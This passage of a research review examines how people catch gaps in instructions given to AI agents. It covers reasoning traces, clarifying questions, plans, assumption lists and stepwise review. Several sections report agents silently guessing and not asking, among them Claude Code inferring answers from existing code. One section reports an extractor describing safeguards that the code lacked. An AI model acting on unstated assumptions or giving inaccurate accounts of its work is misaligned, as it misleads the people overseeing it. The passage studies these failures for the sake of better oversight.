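| Majority answer from several attempts | 0.0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan followed by solution | 26.0% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22.0% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Template adapted to the problem | 14.0% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

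Participants most liked traces that gave a plan followed by a solution, but they located far fewer errors in them than in traces with plain steps. A plan may make the reasoning look well organised even when one of the steps that carry it out contains an error. This would fit the poor results for the flowchart.

The exact figures deserve some caution. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the experiment, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% probably represent about two and five mistakes. The researchers also planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the formats, so they didn't test all the formats on the same problems.

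Even the 95.5% is a best case for the owner, because the traces had about four steps on average and participants knew they were looking for errors. Each planted error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. "A balance above zero" doesn't contradict the owner's instruction or anything else in the agent's trace. None of the planted errors was an omission, like leaving out the disputed invoices, although participants could choose "missing reasoning step" when they classified an error.

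Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement for the six formats ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. People agreed little on the key step even though the traces had only about four steps, so a designer can't assume that the owner will pick out the important half-sentence in a long trace.

### Long traces and tools for reading them

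Real traces are often far longer than four steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites an average trace length of more than 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 English words, for one small reasoning model on mathematical questions.

For *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 100 people to rate several kinds of trace. Traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 received the lowest ratings for interpretability, averaging 3.39 out of 5, and scored 4.59 out of 5 for mental load. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), an earlier paper on this research, includes the ratings for each kind of trace. Participants rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for the R1 traces and 4.55 for summaries of under 100 words.

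The study collected ratings and didn't test whether people could find anything in the traces. A score of 3.39 is also only slightly above the middle of the scale. Still, most people would probably rather read 100 words than several pages, even if the shorter text omits a choice they need to see.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models about their problems with traces. The users complained about length and repetition, and several couldn't connect a conclusion to its premises after the model went back and corrected itself. When looking for errors, one started with the model's plan, another looked for the points where key assumptions or results appear, and a third watched for repetition.

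One of the researchers' examples shows how a skimming reader can miss a doubt that the model wrote down. DeepSeek-R1 had to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977. It first recalled some statistics with phrases such as "but I'm not sure", and later treated them as fact without finding new evidence. The same could happen with an assumption about an instruction. If the owner's agent began with "I'll treat any balance as unpaid for now" and later wrote only about "the 41 unpaid customers", she would see no sign of doubt near the end of the trace.

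Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws a map of the trace and marks steps that look false or don't follow from earlier ones. Its logic check should reject a step that depends on an unstated assumption, so it might flag the jump from "haven't paid" to "a balance above zero". In a test on 13 traces, the tool found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its warnings were correct. Sixteen people who tried it rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, though the study had no comparison group working from plain text.

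Felder and colleagues compared raw traces with two versions of a display from their tool, ReTrace, which groups the steps of a trace into phases with short summaries. Users can open each phase to see the original text. The eighteen participants understood the model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from the two versions of the display than from the raw trace.

A reader can understand the overall strategy and still miss one unwanted assumption. Four experts who tried early prototypes all started with the overview and opened details selectively. One said they usually looked at the summaries and didn't click on the smaller boxes. If the choice about due dates were in one of those boxes, a clearer display could make it easier to miss. A tool for finding gaps might work better if it opened the part where the model rephrases the task and left the rest folded.

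### Whether people look at all

These displays help only people who look at them. In the second Magentic-UI study, only half of the participants used the full text trace, although their only task was to check the agent's work. In the first study, eight of the twelve participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else and review its work later. That is a sensible way to use an agent, but it means they won't notice an assumption as the agent makes it. One participant also found it hard to go back to a trace after missing a point.

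Eight of the nine users in Chen and colleagues' survey said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. The researchers chose people with extensive experience with reasoning models, so this is weak evidence of what the owner of a wholesale firm would do. Cherny's impression that most Claude Code users don't look at the reasoning is probably closer to ordinary use.

Even people who have a tool for reading traces may not use it often. The ReasonDiag participants were somewhat divided about whether they would use it frequently, and their comments suggested that they saw checking a trace as an occasional need. An owner who thinks the reminders went out correctly would see no reason to check the trace.

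### When the instruction is your own

These participants were mostly looking for a model's mistakes in somebody else's task, whereas the owner is looking for a choice she left open in her own. This could be much easier because she knows what she meant. She can see that "a balance above zero" is wrong just by remembering which customers she had in mind, but a person checking an estimated ticket price needs the real price.

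The assigned tasks also gave participants little reason to care about the gaps. The family in the aquarium question was imaginary, so participants could not know its home state, whereas someone buying real tickets knows where she lives. In the third Magentic-UI study, six participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the experiment. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if they had been doing the task to their own standards.

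The person who wrote an instruction can miss its gaps when she reads the trace, because she knows what she meant and will read that meaning into any phrase that merely repeats the instruction. A stranger who saw "customers who haven't paid" in the trace might wonder whether it includes people whose bills aren't due yet.

The experiments also gave participants help that someone looking for gaps in her own instructions won't have. The researchers told them to judge whether an answer was correct, set aside several minutes for each one, and included many wrong answers. Several participants in the third Magentic-UI study said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. And a reader can notice an arithmetic mistake or a false fact because it conflicts with something else, while an unwanted choice about an instruction may conflict only with an intention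 that isn't on the screen.

The owner is probably better than these participants at recognising a wrong choice once she reads a specific description of it, so P(recognised | read) would be higher for her. She is probably also less likely to read the description at all, so P(read | shown) would be lower. We can't tell from the studies which difference is larger.

An experiment could separate the two by having people write instructions for their own tasks and recording which parts of the agent's trace they read. The researchers would have to ask afterwards what each person had wanted at each gap, because asking beforehand would point out the gaps.

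## Clarifying questions: when models ask and how people answer

A clarifying question reaches the owner of the wholesale firm even if she never opens a trace. First, though, the agent has to notice a gap and decide that it justifies an interruption. It then has to word the question so that she understands it, and she has to give an answer that settles the matter. As with traces, the chance that all this works is a product:

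P(noticed) × P(asked | noticed) × P(understood | asked) × P(settled | understood)

Researchers have studied the first two steps mostly with programming tasks and a *simulated user*, a model that answers the agent's questions from the complete instructions.

### Kinds of gaps that models rarely ask about

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. For every deletion, two doctoral students wrote a key question that would recover the detail. The model could ask one question at a time or submit its program. If its question matched a key question, it received the answer. Otherwise it was told that nothing about that point was ambiguous.

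The models did best with gaps about numbers. Of the five models that Fang and colleagues tested without extended reasoning, three asked about every missing rule for rounding or decimal places and about two thirds of the missing units. They rarely asked about other kinds of gaps. No model asked more than 12.5% of the key questions about comparison rules, such as how to break a tie, or more than 16.7% of those about what belongs to a collection and how it changes. Three of the five never asked whether several changes happen one after another or all at once. These percentages look like one in eight and one in six, so the test probably has only a few gaps of each kind.

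"Customers who haven't paid" doesn't specify which customers count. If the owner's agent had the same habits, it would be more likely to ask how many decimal places to print in each balance than to ask whom to email.

Models were much less likely to ask every key question when an instruction had several gaps. With one gap, the best model asked the key question 30% of the time. With two, no model asked both key questions more than 8% of the time. With three, one fewer than in the owner's instruction, the models almost never asked all the key questions.

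Extended reasoning didn't lead Claude Sonnet 4.5 to ask more questions. It asked an average of 0.29 per problem without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it, although the problems had about 1.6 gaps on average. Fang and colleagues suspect that reasoning mostly helps a model work out the consequences of an interpretation it has already adopted.

Newer models still miss most of these gaps. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same 419 problems, plus 80 complete ones, to four models that could ask up to five questions each. They also tried their own method of choosing questions, also called CONTRA.

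| Model | Key questions asked, ordinary prompt | Questions that were key, ordinary prompt | Key questions asked, CONTRA | Questions that were key, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 14% | 21% | 35% | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 16% | 42% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% | 44% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% | 37% | 50% |

With the ordinary prompt, most of GPT-5.5's questions were useful, but it did not ask 85% of the key questions. All four models ran with low reasoning effort. The scoring is also strict, because a sensible question counts as unnecessary if it asks about something the annotators hadn't deleted.

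CONTRA begins by having the model brainstorm questions over several rounds and write two plausible answers, A and B, to each. It drops questions that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer. For each remaining question *q*, the model writes three programs that assume A and three that assume B, and all six run on the same inputs. Let *o*ₐ(*x*) be the output on which at least two of the A programs agree for input *x*, and *o*ᵦ(*x*) the same for B. CONTRA keeps *q* only if

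*o*ₐ(*x*) ≠ *o*ᵦ(*x*) for at least one input *x*.

For the owner's instruction, this test would keep a question about part payments, because the two answers produce different lists of recipients. It would drop a question about whether to sort the customers by name first, because the same people would get the same emails either way. The test identifies choices that change the result, but not which of those changes the owner would mind.

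The brainstorming stage produced most of the key questions within about four rounds, along with many useless ones. So models can often think of the right question when a procedure makes them look for it. In the data science tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly asked about a missing score that it had never mentioned in its traces.

### Gaps that appear after the work has started

An agent may not be able to find a gap by reading the instruction alone. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries, each with three to five gaps. One query concerns "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description.

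The four models in the study solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had complete information. When they had to ask for what was missing, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39% and the others solved 5% to 35%. On the software tasks, the models solved 67% to 85% with complete information, but none solved more than 9% when they had to ask.

These drops are so large partly because the researchers designed tasks that an agent can pass only by closing every gap. An agent that closed each of four independent gaps 61% of the time would close all four in only about 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Many everyday tasks have less strict requirements. An owner who gets the right recipients but a slightly stiff tone would probably be satisfied.

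The timing of an answer also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at different points in long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value once the agent had done 10% of the work, whereas information about inputs, such as which file to use, remained useful until about halfway. After that, clarification of any kind left agents worse off than if they had never asked.

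An agent often has to start working to find a gap, but an answer about the goal helps only if it comes early. This problem is easy to solve in the owner's task because reading the accounts changes nothing. The agent could look through all the invoices, collect its questions and ask her before it sends any emails.

### Whether to interrupt the user

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing details such as error messages. The models almost never asked questions unless the prompt mentioned them. The researchers then gave the models a mix of complete and shortened reports, with three prompts that encouraged questions increasingly strongly.

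Claude Sonnet 4 did best. With the neutral prompt, it failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports. With a prompt that called questions critical to success, that fell to 18%, and it asked questions on only 3% of the complete reports. Other models responded quite differently to the same prompts. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, Llama 3.1 asked them on nearly every report, complete or not, and DeepSeek-V2 asked less often as the prompts encouraged questions more strongly.

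When the researchers required the models to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on shortened reports was 89% of its rate on complete ones, and Llama 3.1's was 54% of its own rate on complete ones. Real vague reports tend to contain more code and error messages than the shortened ones, so the experiment may exaggerate how much agents need to ask.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used one agent to repair the software and another to watch for missing information and decide when to ask. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of underspecified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask questions. According to a blog post about the paper, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), agents resolved 54.8% without any questions and 70.4% with complete instructions. If those second-hand figures are right, the pair made up nearly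 all of the drop in performance caused by missing details.

According to the blog post, the second agent monitors the history of the first one's work. The owner does something similar when she reads a trace, but unlike the second agent, she knows what she meant.

The advantage was much smaller when the CONTRA researchers tried the same idea on their programming problems. The average share of key questions asked rose only from 19% to 24%, while the share of asked questions that were key fell from 42% to 33%. One reason may be that short, self-contained problems give a second agent little work to watch. The software tasks in *Ask or Assume?* come from SWE-bench Verified, which Trinh and colleagues avoided because leading models have memorised many of its problems. The absolute success rates are doubtful because an agent that remembers the repair doesn't need to ask, but memorisation affects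 both arrangements, so the eight-point difference between them is probably more trustworthy.

How often a model asks clarifying questions can depend on the task. Pu and colleagues deleted details from office, tool-use and software tasks and let agents ask a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in 73% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks but only 11% of its attempts at the software tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in at least 81% of attempts at every kind of task, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in the software tasks. Asking questions raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on the tool-use tasks from 47% to 78%, compared with 100% when it had complete instructions.

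Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. One prompt described a user who was waiting to answer questions, and another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 attempts, the model asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Its average score for partial progress was 65% with the waiting user and 56% with the executive. Each question to the executive was more useful, evidently because the model dropped many of the less important ones, but it also dropped some that mattered. A business that tells its agent not to bother people is accepting some wrong guesses, probably without knowing how many.

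Coding products have built-in tools for asking questions, but their agents seldom use them in the middle of a task. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran several products, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, on the tasks from HiL-Bench. Sometimes the agents didn't ask because the product discouraged or blocked questions once they had moved from planning to carrying out the plan. This rule makes sense when gaps are visible at the start, but it works poorly when they appear later.

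Extra instructions and an additional question tool increased Codex's success rate from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded most to blunt orders, such as a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. Claude Code responded more when the researchers forbade it to infer answers from existing code, which it had been doing instead of asking the user. A person could learn about such inferences only from the trace or the result. Each task contains several deliberate gaps, so the figures don't show how often the products ask in daily use.

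### How models word their questions

In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) made 2,250 ambiguous programming tasks by omitting the goal or a technical condition, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. In a separate test, GPT-4o had to write programs for such tasks without asking questions. It succeeded 89% of the time with clarified instructions and 9% with ambiguous ones. Its success rate was lowest with vague terms, at 7%, but only three or four percentage points higher with the other two kinds of ambiguity.

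The eleven models in the main test were far better at asking clarifying questions than those in ClarifyCodeBench. Their first replies covered 77% to 87% of the intentions that the instructions had obscured. But their prompts encouraged clarification, and they could ask several questions in one reply. The contrast is further evidence that models ask good questions mainly when told to.

Li and colleagues also counted how many turns of conversation the models needed. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask several questions at once and recovered 95% of the missing conditions, each after 1.5 turns on average. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns, often because it asked one question, waited, and only then identified something else it needed to know. These averages cover only the conditions that a model recovered, so they can be low even when the model fails to recover most conditions. Aider, a coding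 tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40%.

Li and colleagues consider a single batch of questions more efficient for the user, although it takes longer to read. Pu and colleagues used a judge model to check agents' questions for faults, and the most common fault was asking several things in one question. The judge flagged at least one fault in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts that included questions. The two views are compatible if the agent sends separate questions in one batch, so the user can answer each in turn. Neither group tested which format people prefer or answer more accurately.

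Models can also ask users about things they don't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 often asked for technical details that the person reporting a fault would probably not have. Llama 3.1 tended to ask questions, such as whether any workarounds existed, that were too general to get informative answers. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about the behaviour the user wanted. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information with about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did with six.

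The owner could immediately answer "Do you mean only the 23 customers whose payment is late?" but might not know how to answer "Should I filter on due_date or on invoice_status?", even though both questions could be about the same gap. If she guessed, the agent would treat her guess as an instruction.

A good answer doesn't help if the agent ignores it. When the simulated user told Qwen 3 Coder which files to change, the model often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks where it got this information and 55% of those where it didn't. The two groups contained different tasks, so the answers may not have done any harm, but they didn't help much.

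### What people ask when they follow instructions

People following instructions ask about different things than models do. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, analysed 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. The conversations contained 40 references that could point to more than one thing, such as "this" or "the red end". Only one was even loosely related to a later clarifying question. The builders mostly asked about the task itself, such as which colour or orientation the instructor wanted. They also often acted first and then checked by asking "like that?".

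The researchers then gave several small or older language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. The models asked about unclear references more often than the people had, but asked about uncertainty in the task less often. Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about five of the 16 unclear references to objects or places, while the human builders asked about none.

The people were sometimes wrong to stay silent. When one instructor asked for "the same thing on the other side", the builder went ahead without asking and later had to redo a lot of work. A model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks, a question that might have prevented the rework. But many of the unclear references did no harm. If someone says "that's perfect", it rarely matters exactly what "that" refers to.

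This study offers some evidence that reasoning leads to more questions, contrary to the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 2, an older model, asked 276 questions by default and between 303 and 327 when told to think step by step. Llama 3.3 asked the most, 383, but it was also by far the largest model, so size could explain the count as much as reasoning does. The prompt also required the models to ask whenever an instruction might be unclear.

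Testoni and Fernández (2024), in *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, studied a game in which one person describes a picture and another recreates it. They concluded that people's decisions to ask may be a poor guide to when a model needs help, and built a model that asks when it is uncertain. That approach wouldn't have made the owner's agent ask about the due dates, because the agent wasn't uncertain about them.

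Acting first and then asking "like that?" works well in Minecraft because a builder can remove a misplaced block. The owner's agent can work this way on a draft email, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users make questions look more effective than they probably are in practice. They always know the answer, reply immediately and never lose patience. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user even knew which files needed changing, which someone reporting a fault often wouldn't. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may be more cooperative than real people. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that found such simulations to be biased and to misrepresent how users behave.

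The simulated users also tell agents which gaps matter. In HiL-Bench, the user replies "irrelevant question" when a question misses all the planned gaps, and in Pu and colleagues' tests the user tells the agent to use its best judgement. A real owner may instead answer an unimportant question, and the agent will then follow a preference she made up on the spot.

Real people also leave things out. The annotators had a complete instruction to pass on through a chat and seldom conveyed all of it, while the owner has no complete instruction to copy from. If the agent asks her two questions at once, she may well answer "yes" and return to her work.

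Simulated users are less helpful than people in one respect, though, because they answer only the question they are asked. If the agent asked the owner whether to include customers who have paid part of their bill, she might reply, "Yes, if they're late, but leave out anyone with a complaint." Her answer would also fill two other gaps, including one the agent didn't know about. The benchmarks don't allow such replies because they would make the results hard to compare, so the benchmarks can't measure how often people give them.

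They can't measure the downsides of an interruption either. Pu and colleagues describe three: the user has to switch attention, the work stops until she replies, and too many questions may undermine her trust. But their executive and waiting user were only sentences in a prompt, so no real person was interrupted. If the owner is with a customer when the question arrives, the reminders might go out a day late. That delay would be worth accepting to avoid 18 unjustified emails, but not to settle a question about the subject line.

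### What users think but don't type

An agent wouldn't need to ask if it could work out what the user had left unsaid. To study this, Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people to chat with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about everyday tasks of their own choice. As they chatted, the participants wrote 10,174 notes, hidden from the model in the conversation, about why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply.

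In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. According to a private note, the user has little experience of international travel and is anxious about it. The model replies with a standard checklist, which the user finds generic because it ignores the conference they are travelling to. In their next message, the user doesn't mention this disappointment and only asks for a structured breakdown.

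Leading models were poor at inferring such notes from the conversations. This is a good argument for asking, especially as participants could explain their reasons when given a text box. It isn't conclusive, because many of the notes describe feelings or reactions that wouldn't change what the model should do. People may also write things in a private note that they wouldn't bother to tell a chatbot, even if asked directly.

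Users also seem to rarely report misunderstandings. In the study, only 2.9% of their messages retried or revised an earlier request, while 57% built on one. Jin and colleagues take this to mean that people seldom need to rephrase. But the disappointed traveller's second message could easily be mistaken for an ordinary follow-up, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the model understood. A company that relies on users' corrections to find its agent's mistakes will probably miss many of them.

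### Training and instructing models to ask

Trinh and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how coding agents are tested. Most tests supply complete instructions and score only the final result. If a detail is missing, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same score as one that asked. Developers who improve their models on such tests have no reason to teach them to ask.

HiL-Bench therefore also scores the questions. Precision here is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

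Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't score well by asking about everything. If it resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its combined score is about 15%. Trinh and colleagues used a reward based on this score to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between database and software work.

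Other researchers reward different qualities in a question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes training for software tasks that accounts for whether a question is relevant and whether the user could answer it, which should discourage questions about field names. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes a reward for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, rather than ones that merely sound fluent or polite. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the model's own predictions. The distinction is useful because the owner can say whom she wants to email but can't help an agent that is unsure how to write a database query.

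A developer who can't retrain a model can change its instructions. One prompt, from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), tells the agent to rate how open a request is before each action. A score of 0 means that the request settles everything. A score of 0.5 means that it leaves at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means that critical details are missing. If *u* is the score and *θ* a threshold set by the developer, the agent must ask whenever

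*u* ≥ *θ*.

For anything left open, the prompt has the agent consider "would a real user genuinely be satisfied with ANY valid option". This is close to the definition of a harmful gap, and it gives the agent a reason to skip questions about trivial details. Lowering the threshold for asking makes the agent ask more and assume less, so the developer decides for the owner how often the agent will interrupt her.

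The score can reflect only what the agent considers, so an agent that has already interpreted "haven't paid" as "a balance above zero" may give the request a score near 0. However, the prompt tells the agent to be meticulous and look for anything left open, and the brainstorming results suggest that this instruction can help.

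## Showing assumptions, plans and alternative readings instead

An agent can tell the owner how it understood her instruction without asking an open question or making her read its whole reasoning trace. Researchers have tried several ways to do this.

| Design | What it draws on | What the user sees | What the user can change | Does the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption list | The instruction and the finished work | Short statements with alternatives | Any assumption on the list | No |
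| Plan | The instruction, the files and any answers to questions | A few steps | The steps | Yes |
| Stepwise review | Each action as the agent takes it | An explanation and the affected data | The current step | Yes, repeatedly |
| Several readings | The instruction and its context | Each reading with its result | Which result to use | No |
| Test cases | Differences between several attempts | One concrete case at a time | Whether the case is right | Yes |

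All of these are much shorter than a typical trace, but only two of them let the agent carry on without the user.

### Assumptions extracted from finished work

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that lists the choices a model made while writing a program. In one example, the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution made two choices that the request left open: it returned the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, and it returned an empty list if there was no such pair.

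The tool works from the request and the finished code, not from the reasoning trace. It prompts a model to list every design decision that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model then turns its findings into records, each with a description, category, reason, alternatives and severity. A choice counts as an assumption only if the code acts on it and an alternative would also satisfy the request but behave differently for at least one input. This is close to the definition of a gap, applied to choices already made in the code.

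Because the extractor reads the finished work, it can report a choice the agent never noticed making. The owner's agent wrote "balance > 0" without deliberation, but an extractor given this query alongside her instruction might well report that the query includes customers whose invoices aren't due yet. The recorded reason deserves less trust than the reported choice, since the extractor supplies the reason after the fact.

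The developer sees each assumption as a coloured card and can rewrite it or pick one of the alternatives. To find the code that depends on that assumption, the tool then searches for words from the card in the parts of the program where that kind of choice usually appears, and narrows the match to as few lines as it can. A model rewrites those lines, given five lines of context on either side, and the tool leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

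In Wu's tests, this changed less code than the other methods, including asking a model to edit the whole program. But only 83% of the revised programs compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Most failures came from choices that depended on each other. For example, replacing a weak method of protecting passwords with a stronger one could break the code for rejecting a wrong password, which the tool had linked to the old method. Even a program that compiles may not do what the revised card describes.

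Wu tested the extraction on 180 ambiguous programming tasks with 676 known assumptions. The best combination of open models reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.816 when an extracted assumption only had to belong to the same category as a known one. Under that rule, an extractor could get credit for noticing some decision about error handling while describing the wrong one. When the description also had to match, the score fell to 0.662.

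GPT-4o drafted the list of known assumptions, and human developers checked only the 109 assumptions from 30 of the tasks. So for the other 150 tasks, the score measures agreement with another model, and an assumption that GPT-4o overlooked doesn't count as missed.

The extractors also reported assumptions that the code didn't contain. In one case, the extractor reported that login tokens expired after an hour, although the program had no expiry. A developer who trusted that card would believe the program was safer than it was. An extractor also missed that a program kept its users only in memory and would lose them when it stopped. The only sign of this was the line "users = {}", which creates an empty collection.

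Wu also prompted a model for questions to put to the user before writing the code. On the 30 specially written tasks, these questions scored 0.37 against the known assumptions, compared with 0.59 for the extraction prompt. This is some evidence that looking at finished work reveals choices that questions written beforehand miss. But the scoring favours extraction, because a sensible question about something else counts as a mistake. Wu's experiments involved no users, so they didn't test whether developers would spot an unwanted assumption on a card.

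### Plans shown before the work

Many coding tools, including Claude Code and Cursor, can show the user a plan before changing anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that planning with the agent was one of four ways the developers oversaw its work. The others were setting controls in advance, monitoring the agent as it worked and reviewing the result.

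In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for an agent in Excel and compared the agent with and without it. Each of the 24 participants did one task with plan mode and one without, such as drawing up a household budget or choosing a film from a large table. In plan mode, the agent first asked clarifying questions, then presented a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps. If a participant left an important question unanswered, the agent made an assumption and stated it in the plan. Participants could edit or reorder the steps, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps.

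The researchers counted the requirements that people expressed and noted what had prompted each one. These are the averages per task:

| | Unprompted | Replying to a question | After seeing the plan | After seeing changes to the workbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With plan mode | 3.1 | 4.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Without plan mode | 4.3 | 0.2 | – | 3.1 |

Questions drew out nearly six times as many requirements as the plan did. The comparison favors questions, because they came first and covered much of what people wanted to say. Even so, the plan seems to have added little. Only ten of the 24 participants changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited its steps directly, although 14 spoke positively about being able to.

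When the agent showed no plan and asked few questions, people expressed 3.1 requirements after it had edited the workbook. The customer in the Dutch software project also discovered requirements this way. A budget with a missing category is probably easier to criticise than a sentence about adding expense categories.

The finished workbooks had similar contents in both modes, and participants were about equally satisfied with them. Tasks took 10.4 minutes each in plan mode, compared with 8.8 in the other mode, but participants spent fewer turns on later corrections. Whether a correction comes before or after the work may not matter much for a spreadsheet, but it matters a great deal for the owner's emails.

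Her plan would need the right level of detail, though. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to leave out low-level implementation details, which makes sense for people who don't want to read formulas. But a plan without those details, like a vague summary, could hide the condition in the owner's database query. A single step such as "Find all 41 customers with a balance, including 18 who aren't late" would reveal it.

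Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and how closely the user was involved. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than their ability to correct those actions once they were visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' attempts to intervene during the work didn't improve as much.

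So a plan may be better at preventing problems than at preparing people to catch them. The study doesn't establish that people prevented the problems by finding gaps in their instructions, because making a plan may itself lead an agent to act more sensibly. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which planning improved models' coding without human involvement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that intervention depended partly on whether people could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and a plan that lists every step in the same tone does little to help them recognise one.

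Reviewing a plan can even make the result worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an earlier experiment with agents for everyday tasks, found that plans could be convincing but wrong. Users' involvement in planning improved faulty plans but could damage good ones. Their involvement while the agent carried out the plan helped more consistently. Neither kind of involvement brought users' trust into line with how well the agent performed.

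### Pausing at each step

A plan describes what an agent intends to do, while stepwise review shows the user each action with its result. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, first tried stepwise review with eight people who used a simple prototype to work out a warehouse's orders. The prototype paused after each step to describe it and highlight the cells it had changed.

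The participants liked seeing the steps but often didn't know what to do with them. One complained that the agent hadn't explained why it chose one option over the others. Five hesitated to change a step because they couldn't predict how the change would affect later ones. All eight wanted something like a second reviewer to suggest what they should check. Three also had trouble stating their requirements at the start, so the agent made decisions they hadn't known were open.

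The researchers then built Pista, which addresses most of these complaints. Before it starts, it lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It groups smaller operations together and pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees what Pista did and why, the formula it used, and the cells involved, and can ask about the step or correct it. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

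Pista would probably pause at the query that selects the customers. The owner would see the condition "balance > 0" and could look through the 41 selected rows. She might not understand the condition, but she could easily recognise a customer who always pays on time.

Sixteen people used both Pista and a version without these features, which made its changes directly and then summarised them. They completed 53% of the required subtasks with Pista and 50% without it. On average, 2.12 problems were identified per session with Pista and 1.75 without, counting those that the tool itself pointed out. These differences are small for so few participants. Pista more clearly helped participants understand the agent's work. They made about 50% more relevant points with Pista when explaining what the agent had done and why.

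Several participants said that Pista's steps resembled how they would have done the task themselves, which made departures from their own approach easier to notice. This is promising for finding gaps in instructions, but the experiment didn't study that. An expert had confirmed that both tasks were unambiguous, so participants were mainly looking for errors and checking whether the agent had met stated requirements.

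Fifteen of the 16 participants used the branches, but only nine used the list of decisions at the start and six looked at the formulas. The list is the feature most directly concerned with gaps, and some of those who used it said it had revealed discrepancies they would otherwise have missed.

### Several readings side by side

A model can give the user the results of several readings instead of describing its choice. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) use the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget." The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. Their model writes a database query for each reading, with a short statement of the reading above it, so the user only has to pick one.

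They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to do this by rewarding its answers differently for ambiguous and clear requests. Let *A* be the set of correct answers, *P* the set of answers the model gives, and *m* the number of correct answers among them. For database queries, the rewards are:

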